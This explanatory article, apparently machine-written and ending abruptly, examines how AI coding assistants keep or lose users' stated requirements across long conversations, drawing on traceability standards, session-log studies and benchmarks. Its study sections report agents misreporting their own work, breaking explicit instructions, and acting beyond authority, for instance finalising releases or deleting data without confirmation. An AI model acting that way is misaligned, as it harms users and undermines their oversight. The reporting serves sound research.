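# Keeping track of stated requirements in long technical conversations with AI assistants

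## Requirements, conversations and traceability

People who write software, plan projects or design equipment with an AI assistant usually state their requirements piece by piece in conversation, sometimes over several days, and change some of them as they go. The assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), which produces text, including code, in response to text. Each answer should respect every requirement the user has stated and not withdrawn, even if it is twenty messages old and the latest message doesn't mention it. Engineers of large systems faced this problem long before language models existed, because many people handle a system's requirements over many years. They use the term "requirements traceability" for the ability to keep track of them.

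### How a long conversation works

A turn, which some papers call a round, is one user message together with the assistant's answer to it. In a single turn, a coding assistant may read a dozen files, edit some of them and run the tests before it replies. All this text accumulates in the context window, which holds the text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a developer documentation page for its Claude models, compares the window to a working memory, as distinct from the model's training data. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that every user message and every answer adds to it. A requirement from turn 4 can therefore influence the answer at turn 30 only if some text in the window still conveys it.

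The user controls only part of what goes into the context window. The harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and manages its history, controls the rest. *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which are assistants that act on files and programs as well as talk. It describes the harness as the part that lets an agent observe its environment, take actions, receive feedback and update its memory.

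When a conversation grows too long, the harness or the model's provider can apply compaction, which replaces older parts with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons for this. The conversation has to fit in the context window, and response quality falls as the conversation grows. The model no longer has access to a requirement that the summary omits, unless the harness supplies it some other way.

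Someone or something also has to decide whether an answer meets a requirement. A checker is a program that decides this for one requirement, for example by trying to parse every line of a log file. An LLM judge is a language model that decides it from written instructions, which suits requirements that no short program can test, such as that a field technician must be able to understand an error message. Evaluators can combine the two. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) used a six-point scale to grade code that an AI agent had rebuilt from a written specification. They gave up to three points for tests, because they regarded running the code as the strongest signal that it wasn't broken. They gave up to two points for checks of individual behaviours and one for an LLM agent's overall verdict.

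### What counts as a requirement

A requirement is something the user has explicitly said the result must or must not do. It applies from the turn in which the user states it until the user withdraws or replaces it.

Professional definitions are stricter. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018), an international standard for requirements engineering, defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. The wording should also be precise and unambiguous, and few chat messages would meet these criteria. The standard reserves the word "constraint" for an externally imposed limitation on the system or on how people build it. Papers that test language models usually call any requirement a constraint, so people who read both literatures need to check which meaning is intended.

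Two other things in a conversation look like requirements. One is a fact mentioned in passing ("the sensors report every ten seconds"). The other is a preference the user shows but never states, as when an engineer twice splits the assistant's long functions into short ones. An appendix to NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook separates some of these cases by verb: "shall" marks a requirement, "will" a fact or a declaration of purpose, and "should" a goal. People don't follow this convention when they chat. "No row gets in without a timestamp" is a requirement with no "shall" in it, and "it should log in JSON" may well be one too. A reader of a transcript has to go by what the sentence does in context, and careful readers will sometimes disagree.

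Requirements can also be defined much more broadly. Paltenghi and Chandra treat them as implicit, so that a developer's prompts, corrections and acceptance of the assistant's output all count as expressions of them. This suits their purpose of reconstructing what the developer wanted after a coding session. It works less well for judging whether an assistant kept to what the user told it. Anyone can check an explicit requirement against the wording of a particular turn, but an implied preference has to be inferred, and an assistant that misses one may simply have read the evidence differently. However, counting only explicit requirements leaves out things that users care about. If the engineer mentions that the target machine has 1 GB of memory, a service that needs 2 GB is useless to them even though they never set a limit.

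### An import service in thirty turns

Suppose an engineer and an assistant spend 30 turns building a service that imports sensor data. The engineer states six requirements along the way, changes one and withdraws another.

| | Stated | Requirement | Later change | Status at turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | turn 1 | Use the standard library only | none | in force |
| R2 | turn 1 | Reject rows without a timestamp | none | in force |
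| R3 | turn 4 | Never write to the production database | none | in force |
| R4 | turn 9 | Log in JSON | none | in force |
| R5 | turn 14 | Use at most 512 MB of memory | turn 22: at most 256 MB | in force at 256 MB |
| R6 | turn 18 | Add an `audit_log` function | turn 26: the engineer withdraws it | not in force |

The standard library is the set of modules that comes with a programming language, so R1 rules out third-party packages. JSON is a structured text format that other programs can read easily. The production database is the live database that the engineer's organisation depends on.

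The correct set at turn 30 therefore contains five requirements: standard library only, no rows without a timestamp, no writes to the production database, logs in JSON, and at most 256 MB of memory. It does not include an `audit_log` function.

Suppose that at turn 30 the engineer asks for faster imports of large files without mentioning any of the five requirements. One obvious way to speed up imports is to use a third-party data package, which breaks R1. Another is to load the whole file at once, which may break R5. If the assistant's new version breaks R5 by peaking at 400 MB but meets the other requirements, it satisfies four of the five in force. An answer's persistence is the share of requirements in force that it satisfies, which here is 80%.

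A relapse is an answer that still carries out a requirement the user has withdrawn or replaced. A version that meets all five requirements but still contains `audit_log` has a persistence of 100% and is still a relapse, so a test that checks only the requirements in force will pass it. For R5, a service that peaks at 200 MB satisfies both the old memory limit and the new one, so its memory use doesn't show whether the assistant registered the change at turn 22. Only a peak between 256 and 512 MB would meet one limit and not the other.

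### Following a requirement through its life

The usual definition of traceability comes from Gotel and Finkelstein's 1994 paper, *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*. They spent a year studying how more than 100 practitioners worked, using focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and direct observation, and reviewed over 100 tools and research products. They found quite different definitions among practitioners and in published papers, some based on purpose and others on technique, the kind of information or the direction of the trace. To cover all of these, they defined traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", backwards to its origins and forwards through development, use and later revision.

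They then divide that life at the requirements specification, the document that records what a project has agreed to build. Tracing after the specification follows a requirement into design, code and tests. Tracing before it leads back to the original statements, often several by different people that someone merged into one requirement. Tools at the time mostly supported tracing after the specification. Yet most of the problems that practitioners attributed to poor traceability came from inadequate tracing before it, and their most common complaint was that they could not find or reach the sources of their requirements. When the documents didn't have the answer, practitioners looked for someone who had been there and asked.

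This evidence comes from practitioners' own reports, and the focus groups were all from one British company. But the focus of research has changed little since. *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024) covers 77 articles published from 1992 to 2022 and finds that tracing requirements back to interviews, meeting records and older systems has been studied much less than tracing them forward to code.

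In a conversation with an assistant, the source of a requirement is easy to name because it is a turn in the transcript, and often one person wrote every user message. But there may be no specification. Paltenghi and Chandra observe that when developers build software by conversation, their intent is in the chat transcript and its connection to the code is implicit at best. A requirements record is a list, kept outside the running conversation, of every requirement with its source, wording, status and check. Without one, no document links what the engineer wrote at turn 4 to the code at turn 30.

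The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard defines traceability as identifying and documenting where a requirement came from (the upward path) and which parts of the system engineers allocate it to (the downward path). NASA's *Requirements Management*, a section of the same Systems Engineering Handbook, calls for links in both directions and treats a missing source as a warning. A requirement with no parent may be one that engineers legitimately adopted themselves, as good practice or because of a design decision. Otherwise, either the tracing went wrong or the requirement is "gold plating", something nobody asked for, which the team should remove.

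A trace link is a recorded connection between a requirement and where it came from, what implements it, or what tests it. The customary place to keep such links is a traceability matrix, a table with a row for each requirement and columns for its source and for whatever follows from it. Part of one for the import service might look like this at turn 30:

| Requirement in force | Source | Code | Test |
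|---|---|---|---|
| R2: reject rows without a timestamp | turn 1 | row parser | import a file in which one row has no timestamp |
| R3: never write to the production database | turn 4 | connection settings | |
| R5: at most 256 MB of memory | turn 14, replaced at turn 22 | file reader | measure peak memory on a large file |
| | | `audit_log` | call `audit_log` and inspect the output |

Each row gives the forward trace from left to right and leads from a test or piece of code back to the reason for it from right to left. The rows are useful mainly for their gaps. R3 has code but no test, so nobody knows whether the service meets it. The function `audit_log` has a test but no requirement in force, because the engineer withdrew R6 at turn 26. Under the guidance in NASA's *SWE-052*, the traceability rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, such an element is an "orphan", and the team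 should discuss whether it is necessary and add the missing requirement if it is.

The same guidance advises teams to start the matrix at the beginning of the project, give each requirement a unique identifier, list it only once, and make one person responsible for upkeep, because managing the links is laborious. NASA allows small projects to keep their traces in a spreadsheet, a simple database or a text document, but warns that none of these updates itself when a requirement changes. In the import service example, a matrix from turn 20 would still list R5 at 512 MB and R6 as in force, so anyone who relied on it at turn 30 would build to outdated requirements.

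### Why safety-critical industries require it

The number of traceability links a project needs depends on what is at stake. NASA sorts its software into lettered classes and sets the required links for each. Classes A, B and C need the full chain, from higher-level requirements and system hazards through design to code. Classes D and F need fewer links, but every requirement must still have a link to its verification and to any recorded failure to meet it.

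In aviation, the guideline DO-178B calls for links from requirements to design, to source code and to the executable program, depending on how critical the requirement is. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends documentation that lets a reviewer relate the software requirements to the risk file, the design and the tests. The guidance is not binding, but it warns that design records a company produces long after the work could raise concerns about whether its design process was under control.

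*Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015), the report of a week-long seminar of researchers and practitioners, gives two reasons why regulators want complete traceability links. The links are indirect evidence that the developers followed a sound process, and more direct evidence that they looked for specific hazards and designed the system to deal with them. In both cases, someone who wasn't there when the engineers made their decisions can use the links to check the product against the reasons for it. This is a good argument for keeping the links, but it doesn't show how many defects they prevent.

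Companies also do not reliably produce traceability links. Researchers who examined the traceability information that manufacturers had sent to the FDA under its earlier guidance found serious deficiencies in almost every submission, such as missing paths and redundant links. A later analysis of seven projects in the automotive, aviation, medical and space industries found similar problems. Cleland-Huang partly blames the certifying bodies, which ask for links between almost every pair of document types, give weak reasons for each, and then tend to accept less than they asked for. Practitioners told her that they often add traceability at the end, for compliance. She sees more promise in capturing links during ordinary work, such as by having developers tag each work request with the code that implements it.

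A conversation already produces one such by-product, a dated transcript of every request. Several research groups have also built tools that use language models to help recover links between requirements and code. But Liu and colleagues point out that these tools do not resolve how to keep requirements and code consistent when the requirements change from round to round, as R5 and R6 do.

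## How often requirements are lost in professional use

Some developers publish the transcripts of their work with coding agents alongside the code, and researchers have begun to analyse these in bulk. The largest of three related studies from 2026 covers 20,574 sessions (continuous conversations with an agent) from 1,639 repositories (projects' shared stores of code and its history). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that when developers objected to something an agent had done, the most common reason was that it had broken an explicit instruction, which happened in 38% of the cases identified.

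That figure is a share of complaints, not the share of requirements that agents break. Calculating the latter would require counting every requirement the developers stated, including the ones the agents kept, and the researchers did not do this.

### Three studies of overlapping data

Tang and colleagues took 14,789 of their sessions from GitHub, a website where developers share code. The developers had used a tool called SpecStory to save each conversation as a text file inside the project. The other 5,785 sessions came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset collected from developers who installed Entire.io, a tool that logs agent sessions, and agreed to make the logs public. SWE-chat has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions, and the SWE-chat figures below come from that larger release.

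The third study, *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), classified 74,998 messages by 899 developers in 11,579 sessions. These sessions were also SpecStory exports, and the larger study drew on the same source eight weeks later, so it probably includes most of them. The three studies therefore can't confirm each other as independent studies could.

Developers used an assistant inside an integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which they write and run code, in 12,231 of the 20,574 sessions. In the other 8,343, they typed requests to an agent in a command-line window, where the agent usually does more on its own between messages.

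### What counted as a broken instruction

Tang and colleagues counted a failure, which they call a misalignment, only if the developer visibly objected. Suppose the assistant in the import service example had added a third-party package, which breaks R1. That would count if the engineer replied "I said standard library only", but not if the engineer quietly removed the package or never noticed it.

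GPT-5.4, a language model, read each session as a whole and recorded every failure it found, with quotations as evidence. It then reviewed its 29,896 records and discarded almost half, leaving 16,118. Many of the discarded records described agent behaviour that the developer had not complained about. Others were based on the assumption that an agent hadn't done some work because the chat didn't show it. Two human experts then checked 200 of the remaining records and accepted 93% of them. Finally, GPT-5.4 labelled each record by type of failure, cause, damage and outcome.

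The relevant type is "developer constraint violation", where the agent did not follow an instruction the developer had stated literally. This is broader than a broken requirement because it includes instructions about how the agent should work, as well as what the result must do. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had asked for. Another agent turned a small database change, meant only to allow empty values in one column, into a full migration. The published shares do not separate the two kinds of instruction.

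The labelling model also sometimes applied the label loosely. In the researchers' own example, an agent helping to set up passwordless login changed the configuration in a way that destroyed existing user data, and then made changes that would have deleted the data again. The record describes this as a constraint that the agent "should have" inferred once the loss was visible. The first loss was serious, but it did not break any requirement the user had stated.

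### How often agents broke instructions

The table shows how common each type of failure was among the 16,118 records. A record could have more than one type, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Type of failure | All | IDE | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
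| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The first row amounts to about 6,200 broken instructions, or roughly three for every ten sessions. Failures of all types tended to cluster. After a session with at least one failure, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of containing one, compared with 34% after a session without any.

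Broken instructions make up a larger share of failures on the command line than in IDEs, as the first row shows, but they are less frequent per message. Developers on the command line recorded about 5 failures of any type per 100 messages, and those in IDEs about 13. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives about 2.5 broken instructions per 100 messages on the command line and 4.3 in IDEs. The per-message comparison is also imperfect, because one command-line message often sets off much more work, and the two groups used different agents for different tasks.

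Between February 2025 and April 2026, broken instructions made up a growing share of failures in both settings, but the number of failures per message fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than following instructions, because tests make correctness easier to measure. That would explain the rising share even if developers were seeing fewer broken instructions than before.

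The labels are also less exact than the published decimals imply. Two researchers labelled 100 records by hand, and GPT-5.4 chose exactly the same types of failure for 84 of them. If this one label were wrong in 16% of all records, always in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 22% or as high as 54%. The errors probably cancel out in part. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, it found a similar number of failures and a similar mix. The ranking in the table is probably more reliable than any single number in it.

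### What the failures cost

About 90% of failures led only to wasted effort and lost trust, according to Tang and colleagues. Another 8% caused easily reversed damage, such as a build that no longer worked. Only 11 of the 16,118 failures caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these 11, the agent acted without authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation or deleting work that the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history.

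Severity was the hardest thing to label. The model matched the agreed human answer in 64% of cases, and the two humans initially agreed with each other in only 71%. An average over all failures is also a poor guide to a requirement like R3, which forbids writes to the production database, because breaking it could destroy the organisation's data, while most broken instructions waste a few minutes.

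The researchers also report that 91% of resolved failures needed explicit pushback from the developer, while agents corrected themselves in 3%. A failure entered the dataset only if the developer objected, so a mistake that an agent noticed and fixed first would usually be missing. The figures are therefore not strong evidence that agents rarely notice their own mistakes. The logs also showed a resolution in only 9% of cases. For the rest, nobody knows whether the agent or the developer fixed the problem, or whether it stayed in the code.

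About 1,000 records, or one in six of the broken instructions, were also labeled as misreported work, meaning the agent reported that it had met a condition set by the developer when the conversation showed that it had not. A developer who relies on the assistant's closing summary to check whether it met the requirements will miss these failures.

### How developers keep agents on course

Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

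The pushback figure is about nine times the rate of command-line failures in the larger study, mostly because the two studies counted different things. Baumann and colleagues classified every message separately, so three complaints about one fault count three times. They also counted changes of mind as corrections, so when the engineer in the import service example withdraws the `audit_log` function at turn 26, that would be pushback even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The small model that classified the messages agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. The 45.7% figure is therefore a reasonable indication of how much people steer agents, but it is a poor measure of how often agents break requirements.

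Most of this steering happens in otherwise successful sessions. An LLM judge rated each session in SWE-chat from 0 to 100 for overall success, and 87.5% scored at least 50. The rating covers whether the agent completed the tasks, how the session ended and how efficient it was. A session can do well on all three and still leave one requirement unmet.

Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common kind of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects details of how the agent carries it out. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and 8.0% of other sessions. These labels describe the dominant pattern of a session, so a nitpicker may well also change a requirement, such as lowering a memory limit from 512 to 256 MB. Changes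 to single requirements are therefore probably much more common than mind changers.

*Programming by Chat* shows why requirements accumulate. Only 6% of the messages asked for something new, while 25% adjusted or refined existing work. Developers mostly looked at what the assistant had produced and then told it what else they wanted.

About 6% of messages set terms for how the assistant could act. Some set firm limits, such as "only analyze; do not modify the code" or an instruction to stop and ask if an error occurred. Others left the choice to the assistant, such as "you decide", so the share that set limits was below 6%. Limits were slightly more common in opening messages than in later ones, so in a long session many of them are among the oldest text in the context window.

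Another 7% of messages asked the assistant to write documents, often plans, lists of requirements or progress files. Developers then told the assistant to read these before it started work, or to compare the code with them. The documents are an informal requirements record, which developers seem to have arrived at on their own. However, *Programming by Chat* points out that the assistant writes them from the same loose messages, so the developer has to check the document as well as the code.

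Developers also started fresh chats in the middle of a task. Within a session, a message reporting a failed fix was about five times as likely as usual after another such message. This pattern almost disappeared between the end of one session and the start of the next, although the type of work tended to stay the same. The researchers infer that developers were clearing out context rather than changing tasks. That is plausible, but they worked from the logs and did not ask the developers. In a fresh chat, the assistant has only what the developer or the project files supply, so a requirement that existed only in the old conversation is lost.

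### What public logs leave out

All three studies depend on developers who chose to install a logging tool and publish the logs. These people are early adopters, and many of their projects are small. In *Programming by Chat*, two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, and the median repository had 15 commits (saved sets of changes) over four active days. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. None of the studies covers private company code, where much professional work takes place. The public logs are also a tiny sample of all use. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) drew on 13 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, from June 2026 alone, but it studied the computing load that agents create, not whether they did what users told them.

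Most of the logged conversations are short. In the larger study, the median session had three user messages in an IDE and five on the command line. The thirty-turn conversation about the import service would be longer than 95% of the IDE sessions. The logs therefore provide more evidence about requirements that an agent broke soon after receiving them than about requirements that it had to keep for days.

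Failed work is also more likely to be missing from the data, because Entire.io never publishes a session's log if the developer abandons everything the agent produced. The percentage of all sessions that end this way is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculated that if it were 30%, and those sessions deserved a score of zero, their average success rating would fall from 73 to 51.

The larger study counts a failure only if the developer visibly pushed back, so it misses broken instructions that developers silently fixed or overlooked. It probably also overstates broken instructions as a share of all failures, because people tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction but may just correct a small coding error themselves.

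The logs in the larger study end in April 2026, and agents have improved since. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) restarted real SWE-chat tasks with newer models, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and had another model play the developer. The simulated developer knew all the requirements from the original session and followed up if the agent had left one unmet. When the agent had no added guidance, the simulated developer followed up at least once in 11% to 36% of runs. However, the rate for the same version of GPT-5.6 Sol was 11% in one batch of runs and 28% in another. The results show that newer agents still leave requests unmet, but they vary too much to show whether this happens less often than with older agents.

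All of this evidence comes from software, so it can't provide a rate for hardware design, systems engineering, law or scientific research. Logs may also be less informative in those fields, because users may notice problems later. A developer can run the code and object a minute later, but an engineer who asks for a bracket with a maximum weight, or a lawyer who asks for a contract without a certain clause, may find the problem long after the conversation has ended. One incident in which an agent deleted a user's email, covered later in connection with compaction, shows that the problem also occurs outside code, but not how often.

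### When users say "it forgot"

Practitioners often describe the problem as one of memory. Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025), in *Good Vibrations?*, analysed 134 online posts and their comments and interviewed 11 people about "vibe coding", in which people build software by conversation and read little of the code. One complaint they identified was inconsistent conversational memory. A commenter wrote that in a very big chat the assistant "will forget everything earlier", including patterns and design. Another had learned to "fire" conversations when the answers started getting worse. But one commenter who had written down rules for the assistant reported that it followed all of them. The people quoted are anonymous and used the models of early 2025, and the researchers deliberately did not count how often each complaint came up.

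These people observed an answer that didn't fit something they had said earlier, and inferred that the model had forgotten it. The same answer could come from a model that had the requirement in its context window but didn't act on it, or from a harness that had removed the requirement before the model answered.

The cause labels in the larger study don't show how often assistants forget requirements rather than disregard them; that takes controlled tests. Tang and colleagues attribute only 4% of failures to "context loss", but they told the labelling model to use that label for any conflict with something established earlier, whether or not the agent "genuinely forgot". They attribute 74% of broken instructions to "instruction-following failure", which the model was told to choose when the log showed no more specific cause. The model also got the cause right in only 72 of 100 hand-checked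 records, so the 4% figure could easily be several times too low or too high.

In one case, the cause became known after many users complained in the spring of 2026 that Claude Code had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms varied widely with when people used it and which features they relied on. Anthropic traced the complaints to three unrelated product changes, one of which affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning from such a session once, so that it would resume faster. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic introduced the change on 26 March and fixed the bug on 10 April.

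The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. This is one professional's comment on a company's account of its own product, so it is an anecdote, though an unusually well-documented one. Users who thought Claude was forgetting things had noticed a real bug, which deleted the model's earlier reasoning but not the users' messages. Repeating a requirement more firmly would not have fixed it. The larger study includes SWE-chat sessions from January to April 2026, nearly all of them with Claude models, so some of the objections it counts may be due to this bug.

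## Estimating how many requirements an assistant can keep, and for how long

The public logs can't provide a failure rate, but benchmarks can, because researchers choose every requirement in the test conversations. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover conversations of up to 76 turns. Within about ten turns, models fail more often as the number of requirements grows, but researchers detected no effect from the length of the conversation. Over 50 turns, length also affects the failure rate. Failure rates vary so much with the model and the kind of requirement that engineers who need a number for their own work should measure it, which takes about 30 test conversations.

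### How a multi-turn benchmark works

Benchmark builders need requirements that someone can check from the answer alone, such as "use at most 100 words". They write the user's messages, usually with a language model's help, and choose the turn at which the user states each requirement.

Benchmark builders also choose where the assistant's earlier answers come from. In some benchmarks, the model under test answers every message, so its earlier answers stay in the context window, mistakes included. In others, they supply a finished transcript and the model writes only the last answer. A fixed transcript is cheaper to run and gives every model the same starting point, but letting the model build its own history is closer to real use.

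A checker or an LLM judge then decides whether an answer meets each requirement, and the builders combine the verdicts into a score. Persistence gives partial credit, but most headline figures are all-or-nothing. Per-turn accuracy is the share of conversations in which the answer at a given turn satisfies every requirement in force. The task pass rate is the share of tasks in which the final answer satisfies every requirement in force. The version of the import service that breaks only the memory limit fails on both measures, despite its persistence of 80%. These all-or-nothing scores fall as the list of requirements grows, even if the model keeps each requirement as reliably as before.

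### SEQUOR: fifty turns with the model's own answers

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, collected 1,446 requirements from real chats from 2023. They kept only those that apply to many different tasks, that models don't meet by default and that several LLM judges assess consistently. Typical examples are "Write 2 paragraphs" and "Don't use any pronouns". All the requirements concern language, style, format or numbers, not the content of the answer.

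A language model then generated 50 questions for each of 200 fictional people, based on a day in that person's life. Canaverde and colleagues turned each set of questions into seven conversations that differ only in their requirements, for a total of 1,400. No question depends on an earlier answer, unlike in the import service example, where the engineer keeps revising the same code.

They tested eleven models on all 50 messages, and an LLM judge scored every answer. The judge sometimes rejects answers that meet the requirement, but it can do so at turn 1 as well as at turn 50, so these errors should affect the level of the scores more than their decline. The table shows how many percentage points per-turn accuracy fell between the first turn and the last for five of the seven versions.

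| Requirements in force | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, stated at turn 1 | 26 | 11 |
| Three, all stated at turn 1 | 38 | 24 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | 23 | 12 |
| One at turn 1, a second at turn 11, a third at turn 21 | 65 | 40 |
| Up to three, added or replaced at random intervals | 27 | 9 |

The other two versions add or replace requirements every five turns. The paper's main text gives an average fall of 63 when the user adds requirements one by one.

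Canaverde and colleagues write all these falls with a percent sign, but the figures are percentage points, calculated by subtracting one accuracy from the other. The relative losses are larger. With three requirements from the start, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 24 points and finished below 60%, so it must have started below about 84% and lost at least 29% of its initial accuracy. The falls of 11%, 40% and 9% in the abstract are close to the results for this model, the best of the eleven, and are much smaller than the averages.

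The fall of 63 points overstates the effect of time, because the model has one requirement to meet at turn 1 and three at turn 50. A fairer comparison is with the conversations in which the user stated all three requirements at once. From the turn when the third requirement arrived, accuracy was lower in the conversations that had added them gradually. Adding requirements gradually therefore seems to reduce accuracy in itself, which is a problem for engineers, who rarely know all their requirements at turn 1.

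When the user replaced a requirement, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then declined faster than it had at the start of the conversation. When the user replaced the requirement every ten turns, accuracy at turn 50 was 23 points below its turn 1 level, even though the latest requirement was only nine turns old. The drop was only slightly larger when a single requirement had stood for 49 turns. This suggests that restating a requirement late in a long conversation helps, but that the benefit can fade within ten turns.

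Part of the decline may come from the test software. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest messages, which could include the requirement. Most of the models had windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens (word fragments), and conversations with GPT-oss-120B averaged 95,000 tokens in the single-requirement version, with wide variation. Dropped messages can't explain the decline in the version where requirements were added and replaced at random, because every requirement in force was at most 15 turns old.

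Results also varied widely between models. With a single requirement, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 5 points and Gemma3-4B lost 55. Model size did not reliably predict the loss, since GPT-oss-120B lost 36 points and the far smaller Qwen3-4B lost 13.

### ComplexIF: up to ten turns with fixed answers

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter conversations with harder requirements. In 1,245 of its tasks, the user states one to three formatting requirements over four to ten messages, and a program checks the final answer. One such requirement is that every sentence after the first must start with the last word of the previous one. Another 1,471 tasks have requirements that call for judgement, such as staying in character as a tour guide, and an LLM judge checks most of these.

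GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, both strong models, wrote the assistant's earlier answers. These models also attempted the final answer up to eight times, and Xu and colleagues kept a task only if at least one attempt met every requirement. A failure on one of these tasks therefore doesn't mean the task was impossible.

Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the formatting tasks, passing 48.4% of them. The average was 25.1%. Models did much better on the tasks that call for judgement, with pass rates from 53.0% for Qwen3.5 4B to 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

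The formatting checks are so strict that Claude Opus 4.6 failed one whole task because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The hardest requirement is to write a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order, which 12 of the 14 models never managed. The low pass rates therefore don't mean that an assistant will ignore an instruction like "log in JSON" half the time.

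The average pass rate on the formatting tasks fell as the number of requirements rose, from 33.4% with one to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual requirements that models met stayed between 33% and 40%, so each requirement was about as hard to meet alongside others as alone. The pass rate fell because models had more chances to miss a requirement.

Xu and colleagues detected no effect of conversation length. They found that models met requirements from the opening message about as often as those the user had stated just before the final answer. They conclude that the difficulty lies in satisfying several requirements at once rather than in remembering them.

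Letting a model reason before it answers raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22% to 38% and that of Qwen3.5 9B from 16% to 28%, although the models wrote seven to nine times as much text. In the main results, the commercial models used this reasoning step, but eight of the nine open-weight models (those anyone can download) did not. The gap between the two groups is therefore partly due to a difference in settings.

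### EvolIF and Hy-MultiTurn: endurance and revision

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user changes topics, returns to old ones, and adds, changes or removes requirements. The conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row, because a user is likely to give up on an assistant that keeps failing. Across 150 conversations, GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of those turns. Llama-4-Maverick lasted 8.1 turns and met every requirement in 3.9.

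The 14 successful turns were not consecutive. Jia and colleagues also calculated scores for a user who leaves after the first failure. Those scores imply that GPT-5 averaged only six to seven faultless turns before its first failed answer, and Llama-4-Maverick one to two. These averages are more useful to an engineer who wants to know when to start checking.

The researchers also point to sharp drops in the number of surviving conversations around turns 4 and 11, which they interpret as limits on how much complexity models can track. The rules partly cause the earlier drop, because no conversation can end before the third turn.

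*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese-language benchmark of long conversations with many revisions. It contains 209 tasks of 12 to 76 turns, with unrelated chat between the relevant messages. In one task, the user sets dozens of rules for a recipe and later changes an ingredient, which affects several of the others. GPT-5.5 did best of 22 model configurations but met every criterion in only 41.1% of its answers. With partial credit weighted by importance, it scored 77.2%.

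One group of tasks resembles R3, the ban on writing to the production database. In one task, a user in pharmaceutical quality control lists the formal events that justify quarantining a batch, such as a signed hold or an official laboratory result. None of them occurs, but the user asks for a table of quarantine actions that a manager wants to forward. The correct answer reports the situation without ordering a quarantine. Partial-credit scores for this group ranged from 50% to 65%, and reasoning helped less than in any other group.

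These failure rates are not typical, because Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty. They also don't report results by conversation length, so the benchmark doesn't show whether models fail because the conversations are long.

### Why the findings on length differ

SEQUOR shows a large drop during a conversation, while ComplexIF shows none. The benchmarks differ in at least five ways that could explain this.

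The most obvious difference between ComplexIF and SEQUOR is the range of turns. ComplexIF stops at ten, and its estimate of the effect of length is imprecise. Xu and colleagues estimate that each extra turn raised the share of models that solved a task by 0.53 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.46. This is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.4 points per turn to a rise of 1.4. In SEQUOR, the average model lost 26 points over 49 turns with a single requirement. If its accuracy started between 80% and 100%, it lost between a quarter and a third of that accuracy. The same proportional loss from ComplexIF's average solve rate of 26%, spread evenly over 49 turns, would be less than 0.2 points per turn. ComplexIF could easily have missed an effect of that size.

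SEQUOR and ComplexIF also differ in which answers they score. SEQUOR scores every answer, including the one at turn 1, which responds to the message that states the requirement. In ComplexIF's formatting tasks, the scored answer always responds to a later message. If accuracy drops mainly in the first few turns after the requirement is stated, SEQUOR will record the drop and ComplexIF will miss most of it. SEQUOR also compares early and late answers within the same conversation, whereas ComplexIF compares tasks that differ in length and vary widely in difficulty.

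The source of the earlier answers probably matters too. If a model tested in SEQUOR fails to avoid pronouns at turn 8, that bad example stays in its context from then on. In ComplexIF, the earlier answers come from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 and are more likely to be good examples.

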